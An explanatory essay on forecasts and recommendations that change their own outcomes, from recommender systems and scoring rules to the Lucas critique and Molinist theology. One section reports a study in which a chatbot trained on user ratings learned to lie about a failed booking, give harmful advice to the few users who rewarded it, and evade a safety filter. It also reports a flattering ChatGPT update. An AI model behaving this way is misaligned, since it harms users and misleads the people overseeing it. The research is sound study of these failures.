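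In practice a company would not know what determines its users' behavior, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with a model learned from 7,500 records of simulated users' interactions with earlier recommenders. The model ranked the recommenders in the right order. But it gave the long-term recommender without safeguards a combined score of 8.9 instead of the true 6.3, which made the most manipulative recommender look less harmful than it was. The model also relied on an assumed formula for how tastes lead to choices, although it still worked fairly well when that formula was somewhat wrong.

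A deeper objection to the baselines is that people sometimes want their tastes to change, as Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that gradually introduced mushroom recipes would depart from both baselines but do what this user wanted. Someone else might enjoy a kind of video but wish they didn't, and a system that preserved their initial tastes would make it harder for them to change.

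Ashton and Franklin conclude that a platform has to learn people's meta-preferences (their preferences about their preferences) and could ask for consent before showing people something likely to change their preferences. They accept that this would not end manipulation, since a recommender might change meta-preferences as well. Carroll and colleagues had already acknowledged that their safeguards would discourage some harmless changes. The safeguards may still warn a company to look more closely at a recommender, even if they can't be used to tell whether a particular change is good.

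All of these results about changing tastes come from simulations. Carroll and colleagues note that real companies have improved their results by training recommenders for the long term, but that in 2022 nobody had measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurred in practice. This is hard to measure because a platform can record what people choose but not what they would have come to like without its recommendations.

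### Language models trained on users' approval

A company that runs a chatbot can train it on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give its answers. This training rewards the chatbot for a result it can influence, even though the chatbot isn't making a forecast. It can earn better ratings by being more helpful, or by flattering, misleading or manipulating users.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the new ratings.

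In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use, and some gave good ratings to answers that encouraged them to give in. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Here it learned, also within a few rounds, to say that the booking had succeeded. In a third, it learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme. In the fourth, it learned to leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, because users who went ahead gave better ratings later. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this last setting was unrealistic.

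When only some users rewarded bad advice, the therapy chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character, even when they made up just 2% of the total. It gave them harmful advice and answered everyone else appropriately. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference from the original model.

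These settings involve two kinds of influence. The therapist mainly found people who would already reward bad advice, so it could raise its ratings without changing what anyone wanted. The chatbot that advised on risky choices changed what its users did next, and its later ratings depended on that change. The second case is closer to a forecast that alters its own outcome. In both cases, a higher score is poor evidence that the user is better off.

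Two remedies had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data improved the model's results on the standard tests but did little to reduce the therapist's harmful advice, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about the failed booking and learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York, which was harder for the filter to detect.

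The same pattern appeared in larger models from another family, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters. All the models tested are small by today's standards. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training on longer ones was too unstable to show whether the model would learn slower forms of influence. Williams and colleagues did not test real users because repeated deployment would have been expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. They argue that a small minority of real users probably would give such ratings, which is all the 2% result requires.

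Evidence from real people is narrower. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human ratings led language models to convince people that wrong answers to factual and programming questions were right. The study supports the claim that such training can teach models to mislead, but not the more extreme results about therapy, because its participants were evaluating answers rather than seeking help with their own lives.

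In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a paper on the origins of such behaviour, cites OpenAI's account. The company said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the part of the training that limited flattery. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the incident doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It also doesn't show that the model had learned to change users' opinions to get better ratings, since many people may have liked the flattery.

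## Forecasts of what would happen under each action

The hospital in Hudson's example asked for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. Asking for two forecasts also helps with the pupil for whom no forecast was correct. A forecast of 50% or more triggered support (say, tutoring), which cut the risk of dropping out from 80% to 20%.

A conditional forecast gives both figures, 80% without tutoring and 20% with it. If announcements affect the pupil only through tutoring, both figures are right whatever the forecaster announces and whatever the school then does. The school reads the announcement before deciding whether to tutor the pupil, so the announcement can still affect which figure applies.

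The school also needs a new rule, because it no longer has one figure to compare with 50%. It might tutor every pupil whose risk would fall by at least 30 points. A forecaster who knows this rule can work out that the pupil will get tutoring and will then have a 20% chance of dropping out. A single forecast can be correct again, because the school now bases its decision on how much tutoring would help.

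Boeken and colleagues cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which projects global temperatures under several scenarios for future pollution without predicting which one will occur. They also mention forecasters of Covid-19 cases in Germany and Poland who looked only a short time ahead, before new public health measures could have much effect. Such a short forecast wouldn't help the school, because a pupil's graduation is years away and the tutoring starts next week.

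### Blocking every path

Boeken and colleagues call a conditional outcome forecast-invariant if it stays the same whatever forecast is issued. In symbols, with Y for the outcome, A for the action and do(F) for issuing the forecast F,

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

They also used causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects, to work out when this holds. In the school, one arrow runs from the forecast to tutoring and another from tutoring to dropout. Tutoring "blocks" this path because the forecast can influence dropout only through tutoring. Once you know whether the pupil was tutored, the forecast adds no information about the pupil's chance of dropping out.

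Their theorem covers an analyst who knows the graph but not the strength or form of the effects. A correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the conditions in the forecast block every path from forecast to outcome. If they do, the outcome under each action is a fixed quantity, and the correct forecast is that quantity. If any path is open, the graph allows a case in which the outcome takes a certain value unless the forecaster predicts that value. An open path therefore removes the guarantee, but a correct forecast may still exist if people respond smoothly enough.

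Blocking also fails if the action and the outcome share a hidden cause. Suppose a quarter of the pupils have trouble at home. With tutoring, 35% of these pupils and 15% of the others drop out, or 20% overall. After a high forecast, the school tutors everyone, and 20% drop out. After a low forecast, counsellors tutor only the pupils they know to be in trouble, and 35% of those tutored drop out. The dropout rate among tutored pupils therefore depends on the forecast, even though the forecast acts only through tutoring. The school needs the rate that would result if it tutored everyone, and it can't simply take this from the records of the pupils it chose to tutor.

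### Figures that nobody tests

If the school tutors the pupil, it will never find out whether the 80% was right. Boeken and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of correctness. A conditional forecast is observationally correct if it is right for every action that has some chance of being taken, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the actions that have no chance. Because the forecast helps determine which actions have a chance of being taken, a forecaster can influence which of its own figures get checked.

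Ordinary scoring rules fail for decisions. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) credits Hanson with the term "decision markets" for markets in which experts forecast what would follow from each policy. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) identifies the basic difficulty with paying such experts: the client makes only one decision and so sees only that decision's results.

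If the risk is 80% without tutoring and 20% with it, squared error happens to give the forecaster no reason to lie, because both outcomes are equally easy to predict. But if tutoring lowers the risk only to 40%, the forecaster can gain by lying, as in the hospital example. An honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.24. The forecaster can reduce this to 0.16 by claiming that tutoring would raise the risk to 95%, which prevents the tutoring.

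A forecaster can also gain by reporting a false figure that the school does test. Suppose the school provides tutoring only if the forecast risk without it is 80% or more, and the true figure is 80%. By reporting 79%, the forecaster prevents the tutoring and gets an expected error of 0.1601 instead of 0.24. Boeken and colleagues proved that no ordinary scoring rule can prevent such gains for every way a client might respond, even if the outcome under each action is forecast-invariant and every action always has some chance of being taken.

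### Paying for good decisions

One of their two fixes is to pay the forecaster mainly for the client's results. Suppose the school pays one unit if the pupil graduates and nothing otherwise. The forecaster then expects 0.6 units if the school tutors the pupil and 0.2 if it doesn't, so it has no reason to talk the school out of tutoring.

This payment alone doesn't require accuracy. A forecaster who reports 50% without tutoring and 10% with it also gets the pupil tutored, and earns the same 0.6. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse action worthwhile. If the school knows that its options differ by more than 0.3 units, it can add 0.3 × (1 − squared error):

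| Forecast without and with tutoring | School's action | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% (honest) | Tutoring | 0.828 |
| 50% and 10% | Tutoring | 0.801 |
| 80% and 95% | No tutoring | 0.452 |

The school has to know in advance roughly how much its choice matters, and if two actions are almost equally good, the bonus has to be tiny. The payment also has to reflect everything the school cares about. If the school pays only for graduation, the forecaster gains by recommending tutoring that costs far too much or makes the pupil miserable.

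The other repair for single forecasts, which stops penalizing the forecaster for randomness, can also be used here. The school calculates the penalty separately for tutored and untutored pupils. This works even if the outcomes aren't forecast-invariant, as long as an observationally correct forecast exists. But a forecaster who falsely claims that tutoring does harm still receives no penalty if the figure for untutored pupils is right. The method removes the reward for steering the school away from tutoring, but it gives the forecaster no reason to recommend tutoring.

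With either repair, the forecast for an action the school never takes can still be wrong. The school could test that forecast by taking the action it likes less for one pupil in ten, chosen at random. If it also divides each squared error by the probability of the action that produced it, the forecaster's expected penalty is the sum of the expected squared errors for both actions, whichever one the school prefers, so the forecaster does best by being honest about both. Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed this kind of weighting in 2011. The random choice leaves one pupil in ten without tutoring that would have helped.

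Hudson avoids that drawback by having two forecasters compete for the same reward. The client commits to taking an action on which their forecasts differ, if there is one. A false forecast about any action could then be tested, so both forecasters do best by being honest about all of them. If they are honest, they agree, and the client takes the best action. The commitment has to be believable, though, so if two well-meaning forecasters disagree only about how bad a certain action would be, the client has to take that action.

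### When the pupil hears the forecast

The guarantee holds only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through tutoring, so it fails if the pupil learns of the forecast and is discouraged. Suppose the risks are 60% without tutoring and 20% with it for a pupil who doesn't hear the forecasts. If the pupil hears them, both risks rise by a quarter of the forecast risk without tutoring. The correct forecasts are then 80% without tutoring and 40% with it, because 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8 and 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4.

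A correct forecast still exists here, but the pupil's risk now depends partly on the forecast itself. The figure for no tutoring raises the risk of a pupil who does get tutored. If the forecaster lowered that figure from 80% to 50%, the school would still choose tutoring and the pupil's risk would fall from 40% to 32.5%. Nobody would find out that the 50% was false, because tutoring the pupil leaves that figure untested.

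When people react abruptly to a forecast, there can be no correct forecast to give. Suppose an untutored pupil who is told the risk is 70% or more works hard out of annoyance, which lowers the risk to 50%. If told a lower figure, the same pupil relaxes and has a risk of 80%. Any figure the forecaster gives for that pupil will be wrong, as it was with the school's original threshold.

The school could keep the figures from the pupil, which would stop them from affecting the pupil's morale as long as nobody reveals them. It could also add morale to the conditions and ask for four figures, with and without tutoring, for a pupil who has lost heart and for one who hasn't. If the forecast affects the outcome only through tutoring and morale, the four figures are forecast-invariant. But the school can't choose the pupil's morale and may not be able to measure it. To decide about tutoring, it would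 need to know how the forecast will affect morale, which brings back the original problem.

A forecast can also affect the outcome in ways that are harder to notice. A teacher who sees the forecast may expect less of the pupil in class, whether or not the pupil is tutored. Boeken and colleagues accept that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. In Wisconsin, for example, the researchers could not tell how staff responded to a risk label.

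### Learning from records of past forecasts

If the forecast affects pupils only through tutoring, the school can learn the conditional figures quickly. With a single forecast and a threshold, retraining alternated between 20% and 80% forever. Boeken and colleagues proved that when the conditionals don't depend on the forecast, one round of training on them, with enough data and a flexible enough model, gives a correct forecast that further retraining won't change. For this to work, every type of pupil must have some chance of receiving each action. If the school has tutored every pupil with poor attendance, its records contain nothing about how such pupils do without tutoring.

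The task is harder if the forecast may affect the pupil. The school then needs a response model, an estimate of how each type of pupil would do after each forecast it might issue. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) ask when ordinary records are enough to learn such a model. They assume that forecasts change people's outcomes but not their features.

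The main obstacle is that most models always give the same forecast to people with the same features. Suppose a model's forecast risk p equals the share x of lessons a pupil has missed, and the true dropout rate is 0.3x + 0.5p. Since p always equals x, the recorded rate is 0.8x. An analyst could attribute this to absences alone, to forecasts alone or to any mixture of the two, and each explanation would fit the records perfectly.

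The two analysts disagree once the model changes. Under the old model, 64% of pupils who missed 80% of their lessons drop out. If a new model halves these pupils' forecast to 40%, the analyst who blames absences expects the dropout rate to stay at 64%, and the analyst who blames forecasts expects it to fall to 32%. It actually falls to 44%. More data collected under the old model would not have shown which analyst was closer.

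Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe several ways to separate the two effects. The simplest is to add random noise to the forecasts, which some institutions already do to protect people's privacy. Pupils with the same attendance then receive different forecasts, and the school can compare their results. The school learns only about forecasts that such pupils had some chance of receiving, so if the noise shifts forecasts only slightly around 80%, it can't be certain what would happen under a forecast of 20%.

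A complicated model can also help separate the effect of forecasts from the effect of absences, if the effect of absences is simpler than the model. Suppose the forecast is x² instead of x, so that the recorded dropout rate is 0.3x + 0.5x². An analyst who knows that absences by themselves raise the rate linearly can attribute the x² term to the forecasts. But if the effect of absences is itself curved, an analyst who assumes it is linear will mistake part of it for an effect of the forecasts.

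When forecasts come in categories, a third way is to compare pupils on either side of a cutoff, as the Wisconsin study did. If the label affects all pupils equally, the result also applies to those far from the cutoff.

The researchers tested these ideas on US census data, to which they added simulated effects of forecasts. When the recorded forecasts came from a fixed linear formula, a system that used them attributed the whole outcome to them, and it did worse than a system that ignored them when a new model made the forecasts. After the researchers made the old forecasts noisy, more complex or rounded, the system that used them did about as well as one trained on data from the new model. The simulations met the method's assumptions, so they don't show how often real records meet them.

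Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend recording every forecast alongside its outcome, which few public datasets do. They also recommend changing models gradually. Even good records of individual pupils can mislead a school that changes every pupil's forecast at once, because the whole class may then compete for the same tutors.

### How many forecasts a test needs

An institution can check whether its forecasts matter at all by assigning them at random, as a drug trial assigns treatments. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, worked out how many people this takes. If the outcome has probability a after one forecast and b after the other, the number needed in each group is about

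N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

where 3.84 is the cutoff for the usual 5% significance level. If one forecast leads to an 80% dropout rate and the other to 20%, about six pupils per group are enough. If the rates are 80% and 75%, the school needs about 540, and if they are 80% and 79% it needs about 12,500. Even these numbers are optimistic. They make the expected result only just significant, so the test would miss the effect about half the time, and detecting it four times out of five takes roughly twice as many pupils.

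Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects that are too small to detect with the available sample "regions of indistinguishability". They found an example in data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Placement affected clicks in the men's section, but so slightly that tests on samples of 100,000 detected the effect only about half the time. They found no effect in the women's section. Placement isn't really a forecast, but they knew of no dataset made for this purpose.

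Their test compares averages, so opposite reactions can cancel out. If a warning makes half the pupils give up and the other half work harder, the overall dropout rate may not change. The test can therefore show that forecasts matter, but not that they are harmless. It could also check whether forecasts affect dropout only through tutoring. The school would vary the forecast at random while keeping the tutoring the same, and any difference in dropout would show that forecasts also affect it in another way.

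### One model for opposite goals

A school might use its response model to make accurate forecasts, to raise graduation, or to balance graduation against the cost of tutoring. Kim and Perdomo (2023) asked in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* whether a single model could serve all these goals without retraining. They assumed that decisions, including forecasts, affect people's outcomes but not their features, and that each combination of person and decision has a fixed chance of each outcome.

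If the school knew all those chances, it could calculate the average loss from each possible decision for each pupil and choose the decision with the lowest. If its goal changed, it could redo the calculation with the same chances. But the true chances may be far too complicated to learn, and an approximate model can be useless even if its averages are right.

For example, suppose half the pupils need help with mathematics and half need help with reading. The right tutor lowers a pupil's dropout risk to 20%, and the wrong one leaves it at 80%. If the school assigns tutors at random, half the pupils in each group drop out, as do half the pupils assigned to each kind of tutor. A standard regression that gives pupils and tutors separate effects will therefore predict a 50% risk for every pupil. This prediction is correct on average but doesn't help the school choose a tutor.

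Kim and Perdomo therefore look for a model that passes a specific set of tests. They start with a list of goals, each expressed as a loss, and a list of rival decision rules. The model must predict the average loss of every rival rule for every goal to within a small error ε. It must do the same for the rules it recommends itself. The rest takes three steps:

1. The real loss of the recommended rule is at most ε above its predicted loss.
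2. Its predicted loss is no higher than that of any rival, because the school chose it by minimising predicted loss.
3. The predicted loss of each rival is at most ε above its real loss.

The recommended rule is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best rival for every goal on the list. The goals can even be opposites, such as raising and lowering the graduation rate. Kim and Perdomo call such a model a performative omnipredictor. They proved that one always exists and that its size depends on the complexity of the goals and rival rules, not the complexity of people.

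The method looks for a test that the current model fails, corrects the model and repeats. The number of corrections grows at most in proportion to 1/ε². The method makes no assumption about how decisions affect outcomes, but it needs data from a trial in which the school made decisions at random. The guarantee covers only the goals and rules on the lists, so if every rival rule is poor, the recommended one may be too.

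Earlier methods fixed the choice between forecasting and steering during training. Here the school, or anyone else who obtains the model, can make that choice after training. The same model can be used to find the best way to keep pupils in school or the best way to make them leave.

### When the policy changes

This all assumes that the conditional figures stay the same when the school starts using them. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that they often don't. Governments were using statistical models of the economy to compare policies, and trusted them partly because they made good short-term forecasts. Lucas argued that this success was no evidence that the models could compare policies. The models summarised people's decisions under past policies, and people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes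 those expectations, which changes the relations in the model.

His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Some economists concluded that a government could buy lower unemployment with permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's model, sellers who see their own price rise can't tell whether demand for their product has grown or all prices are rising. They produce more if prices rise faster than they expected. With one choice of numbers,

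extra output = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If people expect 2% inflation and get 4%, output rises by 1%. As long as expectations stay at 2%, inflation and output are reliably linked in the records. But if the government makes 4% inflation permanent, people come to expect it and the extra output disappears. Output can also respond less to unexpected inflation if inflation becomes more erratic, because sellers learn to treat a rise in their own price as part of a general rise in prices.

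A forecast can also underestimate an action's effect. An earlier study of tax credits for buying equipment had in effect assumed that firms would expect the credit to be permanent. Firms that expect it to end soon have a reason to buy before it does. For a credit that lasts a year on average and returns after about five, Lucas calculated an effect roughly 4.5 times as large as the study's assumption would imply, though a more realistic treatment of delays would probably reduce this.

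A conditional can fail in the same way even if it doesn't depend on the forecast. Suppose the school got its figures of 80% and 20% when tutoring was rare and unexpected. If it then promises tutoring to every pupil at risk, some may stop doing homework because they expect help later, and others may miss lessons to qualify. Each pupil's risk may still be the same whatever the forecaster announces, but it now depends on the school's rule, which affects pupils through their expectations as well as through tutoring.

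A randomised trial doesn't remove this difficulty. Pupils who know that a lottery decides who gets a tutor can't count on having one, so the trial measures how pupils behave under a lottery. Kim and Perdomo's method would learn those responses accurately, but the responses could still change once the school promised tutors instead of assigning them by lottery.

This matters more when the outcome depends on people's expectations. A tumour's response to radiotherapy doesn't depend on expectations about hospital policy, so estimates of survival with and without treatment should hold up better under a new treatment rule than estimates of how pupils respond to tutoring would under a new tutoring rule. Lucas also thought that people's responses could become predictable if the government announced a clear rule and kept to it. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will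 respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

The school could follow this advice by treating its rule as one of the conditions. It would then ask how the same pupil would do with tutoring under a lottery and with tutoring under a promise. But it has records only for the rules it has tried, and a pupil's response to each rule may depend on what the school did before.

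## Middle knowledge: knowing what people would do before deciding anything

Luis de Molina held that God knows, before deciding anything, how every possible person would respond to every situation. He proposed this middle knowledge to show that God can plan the whole course of history, which theologians call providence, even though people act freely. Molina held what philosophers now call a libertarian view of freedom, on which an act is free only if nothing beforehand determines it and the person could have done something else. God therefore cannot cause people's choices without making them unfree, but a plan that depends on choices left to people seems to risk failure.

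*Middle Knowledge in the Middle of the 17th Century* (Andersen, 2023) traces the idea to Jesuit teachers at Coimbra and Évora in the 1560s. Molina and another Jesuit, Pedro da Fonseca, both claimed to have invented it, but Molina published it first, in his *Concordia* of 1588. Rival Dominican theologians attacked it at once. *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil* (Adams, 1977) explains that the Dominicans seemed to hold that God causes human actions. The Jesuits answered that God causes only the circumstances, knowing what people would freely do in them.

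The Jesuits' favourite evidence was a story from the first book of Samuel. David was in the city of Keilah when he heard that King Saul planned to besiege it. He asked God whether Saul would come and whether the townspeople would hand him over. God answered yes to both, so David left, and neither event took place. The Jesuits read God's answers as conditionals. If David stayed, Saul would besiege the city, and if Saul besieged it, the people would surrender David. David's escape would have falsified unconditional predictions, but it didn't falsify these conditionals, just as a pupil who gets a tutor and graduates doesn't disprove a forecast of what would have happened without one.

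### Three stages in order of explanation

Molina divided God's knowledge into three stages, which come in order of explanation, not in time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* illustrates this with a sum. To know that one plus one equals two, God must understand what "one" and "plus" mean, but there was never a time when God understood the words and did not know the answer.

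The stages differ in whether the facts could have been otherwise and in whether they depend on God's will. Cohen, in *Counterfactuals of Divine Freedom*, calls a truth prevolitional for a person if no act of that person's will makes it true, even in part. The biblical story of Eve, whom a serpent tempted to sin, gives an example of each stage:

| Stage | What God knows about Eve | Could it have been otherwise? | Is it prevolitional for God? |
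|---|---|---|---|
| Natural knowledge | If a serpent tempted her, she could sin or refuse | No | Yes |
| Middle knowledge | If a serpent tempted her, she would sin | Yes | Yes |
| Free knowledge | A serpent tempts her and she sins | Yes | No |

Natural knowledge covers all necessary truths, including those of logic and mathematics, and everything that is possible. Free knowledge covers what actually happens. It depends on God's decision to create this world and comes just after that decision in the order of explanation. Middle knowledge lies between the two. Like natural knowledge, it does not depend on God's will, but like free knowledge, it concerns facts that could have been different.

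Middle knowledge consists mainly of counterfactuals of freedom, which have the form "if person P were in circumstances C, P would freely do A". The word "counterfactual" is slightly misleading, because the circumstances sometimes do arise. For example, the serpent does tempt Eve in the story, but the conditional about what she would freely do if tempted is still a counterfactual of freedom.

The circumstances in such a conditional have to be complete, including everything that could influence the choice. Ordinary conditionals leave most of this out, and adding a detail can make a true one false. Perhaps Eve would sin if a serpent tempted her, but not if Adam had warned her about snakes just beforehand. A God who knew only the first conditional could not rely on it when planning a day on which Adam gives the warning.

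Even complete circumstances cannot include the truth of the conditional about what a person would do in them. Cohen imagines a man called Roy, who would order pizza and not spaghetti in a certain restaurant. If the description of the restaurant included that fact, it would guarantee by logic alone that Roy ordered pizza, and he could not have ordered anything else.

### How God plans with the conditionals

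Climenhaga and Rubio (2021), in *Molinism*, point out that God could have sent a toad to tempt Eve instead. Suppose that she would give in to the serpent but refuse the toad. God's planning then goes as follows:

1. By natural knowledge, God knows of four possible histories. Either animal might tempt Eve, and she might sin or refuse in each case.
2. By middle knowledge, God knows that she would sin with the serpent and refuse with the toad. This leaves two histories that God can bring about.
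3. God compares the two and decides which animal to send.
4. From that decision and the conditionals, God knows what Eve will do.

In philosophy, a possible world is a complete way things could be. A world is feasible if it fits all the true counterfactuals of freedom, and God can bring about only feasible worlds. The history in which the serpent tempts Eve and she freely refuses is possible, because she is able to refuse, but it isn't feasible, because she would give in if tempted. God could force her to refuse, but then the refusal would not be free.

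A real plan would involve many choices. Eve's choice changes the circumstances in which Adam acts, and his choice changes the circumstances of their children. God has to use the conditionals to trace all of these consequences, and settles everything in a single decision about whom to create and where to put them.

Modern Molinists distinguish two ways God can bring something about. God strongly actualises an event by causing it, as when God makes the toad appear. God weakly actualises Eve's refusal by placing her in circumstances where God knows she would freely refuse.

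Adams (1991), in *An Anti-Molinist Argument*, remarks that anyone who knew how all possible people would respond to all possible incentives could probably become emperor of the world without being all-powerful. But this power is limited, because God doesn't choose which conditionals about free actions are true. Bergmann (2024), in *Modest Molinism*, calls the true ones "the hand that God was dealt", by no one in particular. When Molinists say that God has full control over free actions, they mean that no free action occurs unless God has arranged for it, not that God can get any free action from anyone.

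Molinists disagree about how much this restricts God. Francisco Suárez, another early Jesuit defender of middle knowledge, was convinced that God could get almost any free act by choosing the right circumstances. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who reinvented the theory in the 1970s, used the limits to explain how a good God could allow evil. He suggested that every possible person might do something wrong in every feasible world, in which case God could not create free people who never sinned. Frigerio and De Florio (2021), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Providence*, accept that this is possible but think that people very probably behave better in some feasible world than they do in ours.

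The restriction could also be far more severe. Rubio (2024), in *Still Another Anti-Molinist Argument*, asks what would follow if the conditionals fixed a single life story for each person God might create. If Smith's story included a conversation with Jones, God could not create Smith without also creating Jones, and God might have few combinations of people to choose from. Rubio argues that any theory allowing this possibility makes God too dependent on facts outside God's control. Molinists can reply that middle knowledge includes only conditionals that specify complete circumstances, which "if Smith existed" does not. But they need a reason to exclude the shorter conditionals that is independent of the problem those conditionals cause.

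Middle knowledge is more useful to God than foreknowledge alone. Suppose God knew only that a serpent would tempt Eve and that she would sin. This knowledge depends on her sinning, so God could not use it to prevent or arrange the sin. The philosopher David Hunt has suggested that God could still use foreknowledge in other cases. For example, if God foresaw that Hitler would order an invasion of Britain, God could send a storm to sink the fleet.

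Frigerio and De Florio reply that unless the storm were a miracle, God would have to arrange earlier weather to produce it, and still earlier conditions to produce that weather. These changes would alter the circumstances in which many other people chose. Without counterfactuals of freedom, God would not know what those people would then do, and the result might be worse than the invasion.

Middle knowledge doesn't solve every problem about foreknowledge. If God already believed yesterday that Eve would sin today, and God cannot be mistaken, it is hard to see how she could avoid sinning. Fischer (2009), in *More on Molinism*, argues that Molinists assume this puzzle has an answer but don't supply one. Their theory explains how God could plan a history of free choices, provided that such choices are compatible with foreknowledge.

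### Whether the conditionals come too late

Critics doubt that anything could make a counterfactual of freedom true when its circumstances never arise. Adams argues that Saul's character and intentions could show only that he would *probably* have besieged Keilah, since a free person can act out of character. Some Molinists reply that these counterfactuals are true without anything else making them true. Others reply that the facts about the world include how people would act.

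Even if the conditionals are true, God can base his decision on them only if their truth doesn't depend on that decision. In *Middle Knowledge*, Adams (1973) argued that Plantinga's account fails this test. Plantinga had adopted a theory of conditionals from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On this theory, "if David had stayed, Saul would have besieged the city" is true if some world where David stays and Saul attacks is more like the actual world than any world where David stays and Saul doesn't attack. Which conditionals are true therefore depends on which world is actual. But that depends partly on God's decision, which is supposed to be based on the conditionals, so the explanation is circular.

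In the 1977 paper, Adams called the conditionals people use to make decisions "deliberative". Anyone who relies on one assumes that its truth doesn't depend on the decision. For example, a school deciding whether to tutor a pupil needs to know the pupil's risk without tutoring, and a figure that depended on the school's decision wouldn't help it decide.

Plantinga replied in 1985 that one thing can depend on a second, and the second on a third, without the first depending on the third. Whether the Allies won the Second World War depends on which world is actual, and which world is actual depends on whether Plantinga mows his lawn this afternoon, yet the Allied victory doesn't depend on his mowing. Cohen thinks that Molinists have a better answer and finds this one unconvincing. Cohen argues that the Allied victory depends only on a part of the actual world that doesn't include the lawn, so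 the first step of the example is false.

Molinists can avoid the circle more simply by denying that similarity between worlds makes the conditionals true. The circle came from the modern theory of conditionals, not from Molina. Bergmann treats talk of nearby worlds as a picturesque way of understanding what a conditional means, not as an account of why it is true.

The same problem can be stated without possible worlds. Cohen imagines Martha, who can go hiking or fishing and freely decides to hike. Her decision seems to make it true that she would hike in those circumstances. But she is in those circumstances only because God put her there. If her decision makes the conditional true, it becomes true too late for God to use it in deciding whether to create her.

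Cohen advises Molinists to deny that Martha's decision makes the conditional true. They already accept true conditionals about people God never creates, who make no decisions. If those conditionals can be true without anyone's decision, so can the one about Martha.

This answer makes the conditionals early enough for God, but it invites another objection, which Adams set out in 1991, building on an argument by William Hasker. Applied to Martha, it runs:

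1. The truth that she would hike helps to explain God's decision to create her.
2. God's decision helps to explain her existence, and her existence helps to explain her choice.
3. The truth that she would hike therefore comes before her choice in the order of explanation.
4. That truth is logically inconsistent with her being in those circumstances and not hiking.
5. If an act is free, nothing that comes before it in the order of explanation is inconsistent with the person's not doing it.
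6. Martha therefore does not hike freely.

Together, the objections leave Molinists with a dilemma. Either Martha's choice makes the conditional true, in which case God cannot use it in planning, or the conditional is true before she chooses, in which case something has already ruled out fishing.

Molinists usually reply that Martha could still have gone fishing. She can't change what God knew, but if she had gone, a different conditional would have been true all along, and God would have known that one instead. Some also argue, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that "prior" and "depends on" change meaning within such arguments, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

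Adams considered the further reply that Martha's choice and the conditional might each help to explain the other. He thought this implausible, because her choice would then help to explain a truth that helped to explain why God created her. He also argued that the reply misses the point of step 5. A free act must help to explain what happens, but it must also be possible for the person not to do it, given everything that explains the act.

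According to Climenhaga and Rubio, the debate stalled because the two sides could not agree on what explanatory priority is. They represent it with a graph whose arrows form no loops, like the graphs Boeken and colleagues used to trace the effects of forecasts. The arrows run from the conditionals to God's middle knowledge, then to God's decision, then to Eve's circumstances, and then to her sin. The conditionals and God's decision both come before the sin in the graph, and together they guarantee it. Climenhaga and Rubio conclude that these facts, along with any deeper facts behind them, fully explain the sin and everything Eve does that influences it. They argue that a person whose act has such an explanation does not act freely.

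In a graph of simple foreknowledge, by contrast, the arrow runs from Eve's sin to God's knowledge. That knowledge doesn't threaten her freedom, but it can't guide God's decision to create her.

A graph without loops won't persuade a Molinist who accepts loops, but most Molinists want the conditionals to come strictly before God's decision, and that decision to come before anyone acts. For them, the Martha argument depends on step 5. They can have conditionals that are true early enough to guide God only if they accept that something can settle what a free person will do before the person does it. Many people believe in libertarian freedom because they think nothing can settle this in advance.

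### God's knowledge of God's own choices

Molina excluded God's own choices from middle knowledge. If God knew, before deciding, which counterfactuals of freedom were true and which world God would create given those truths, God would already know what God would decide. Molina thought that God would then "in no way be able to choose" anything else. He therefore held that conditionals about God's choices become true only through God's decision.

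Molina explained the difference between God and creatures by saying that God's mind infinitely surpasses every created will but doesn't surpass God's own will in the same way. God can therefore grasp what each creature would do, even though the choice is in itself uncertain. Suárez objected to this theory, called supercomprehension, arguing that to comprehend something is already to understand everything there is to understand about it. Unlike Molina, he also held that conditionals about God's choices are prevolitional for God.

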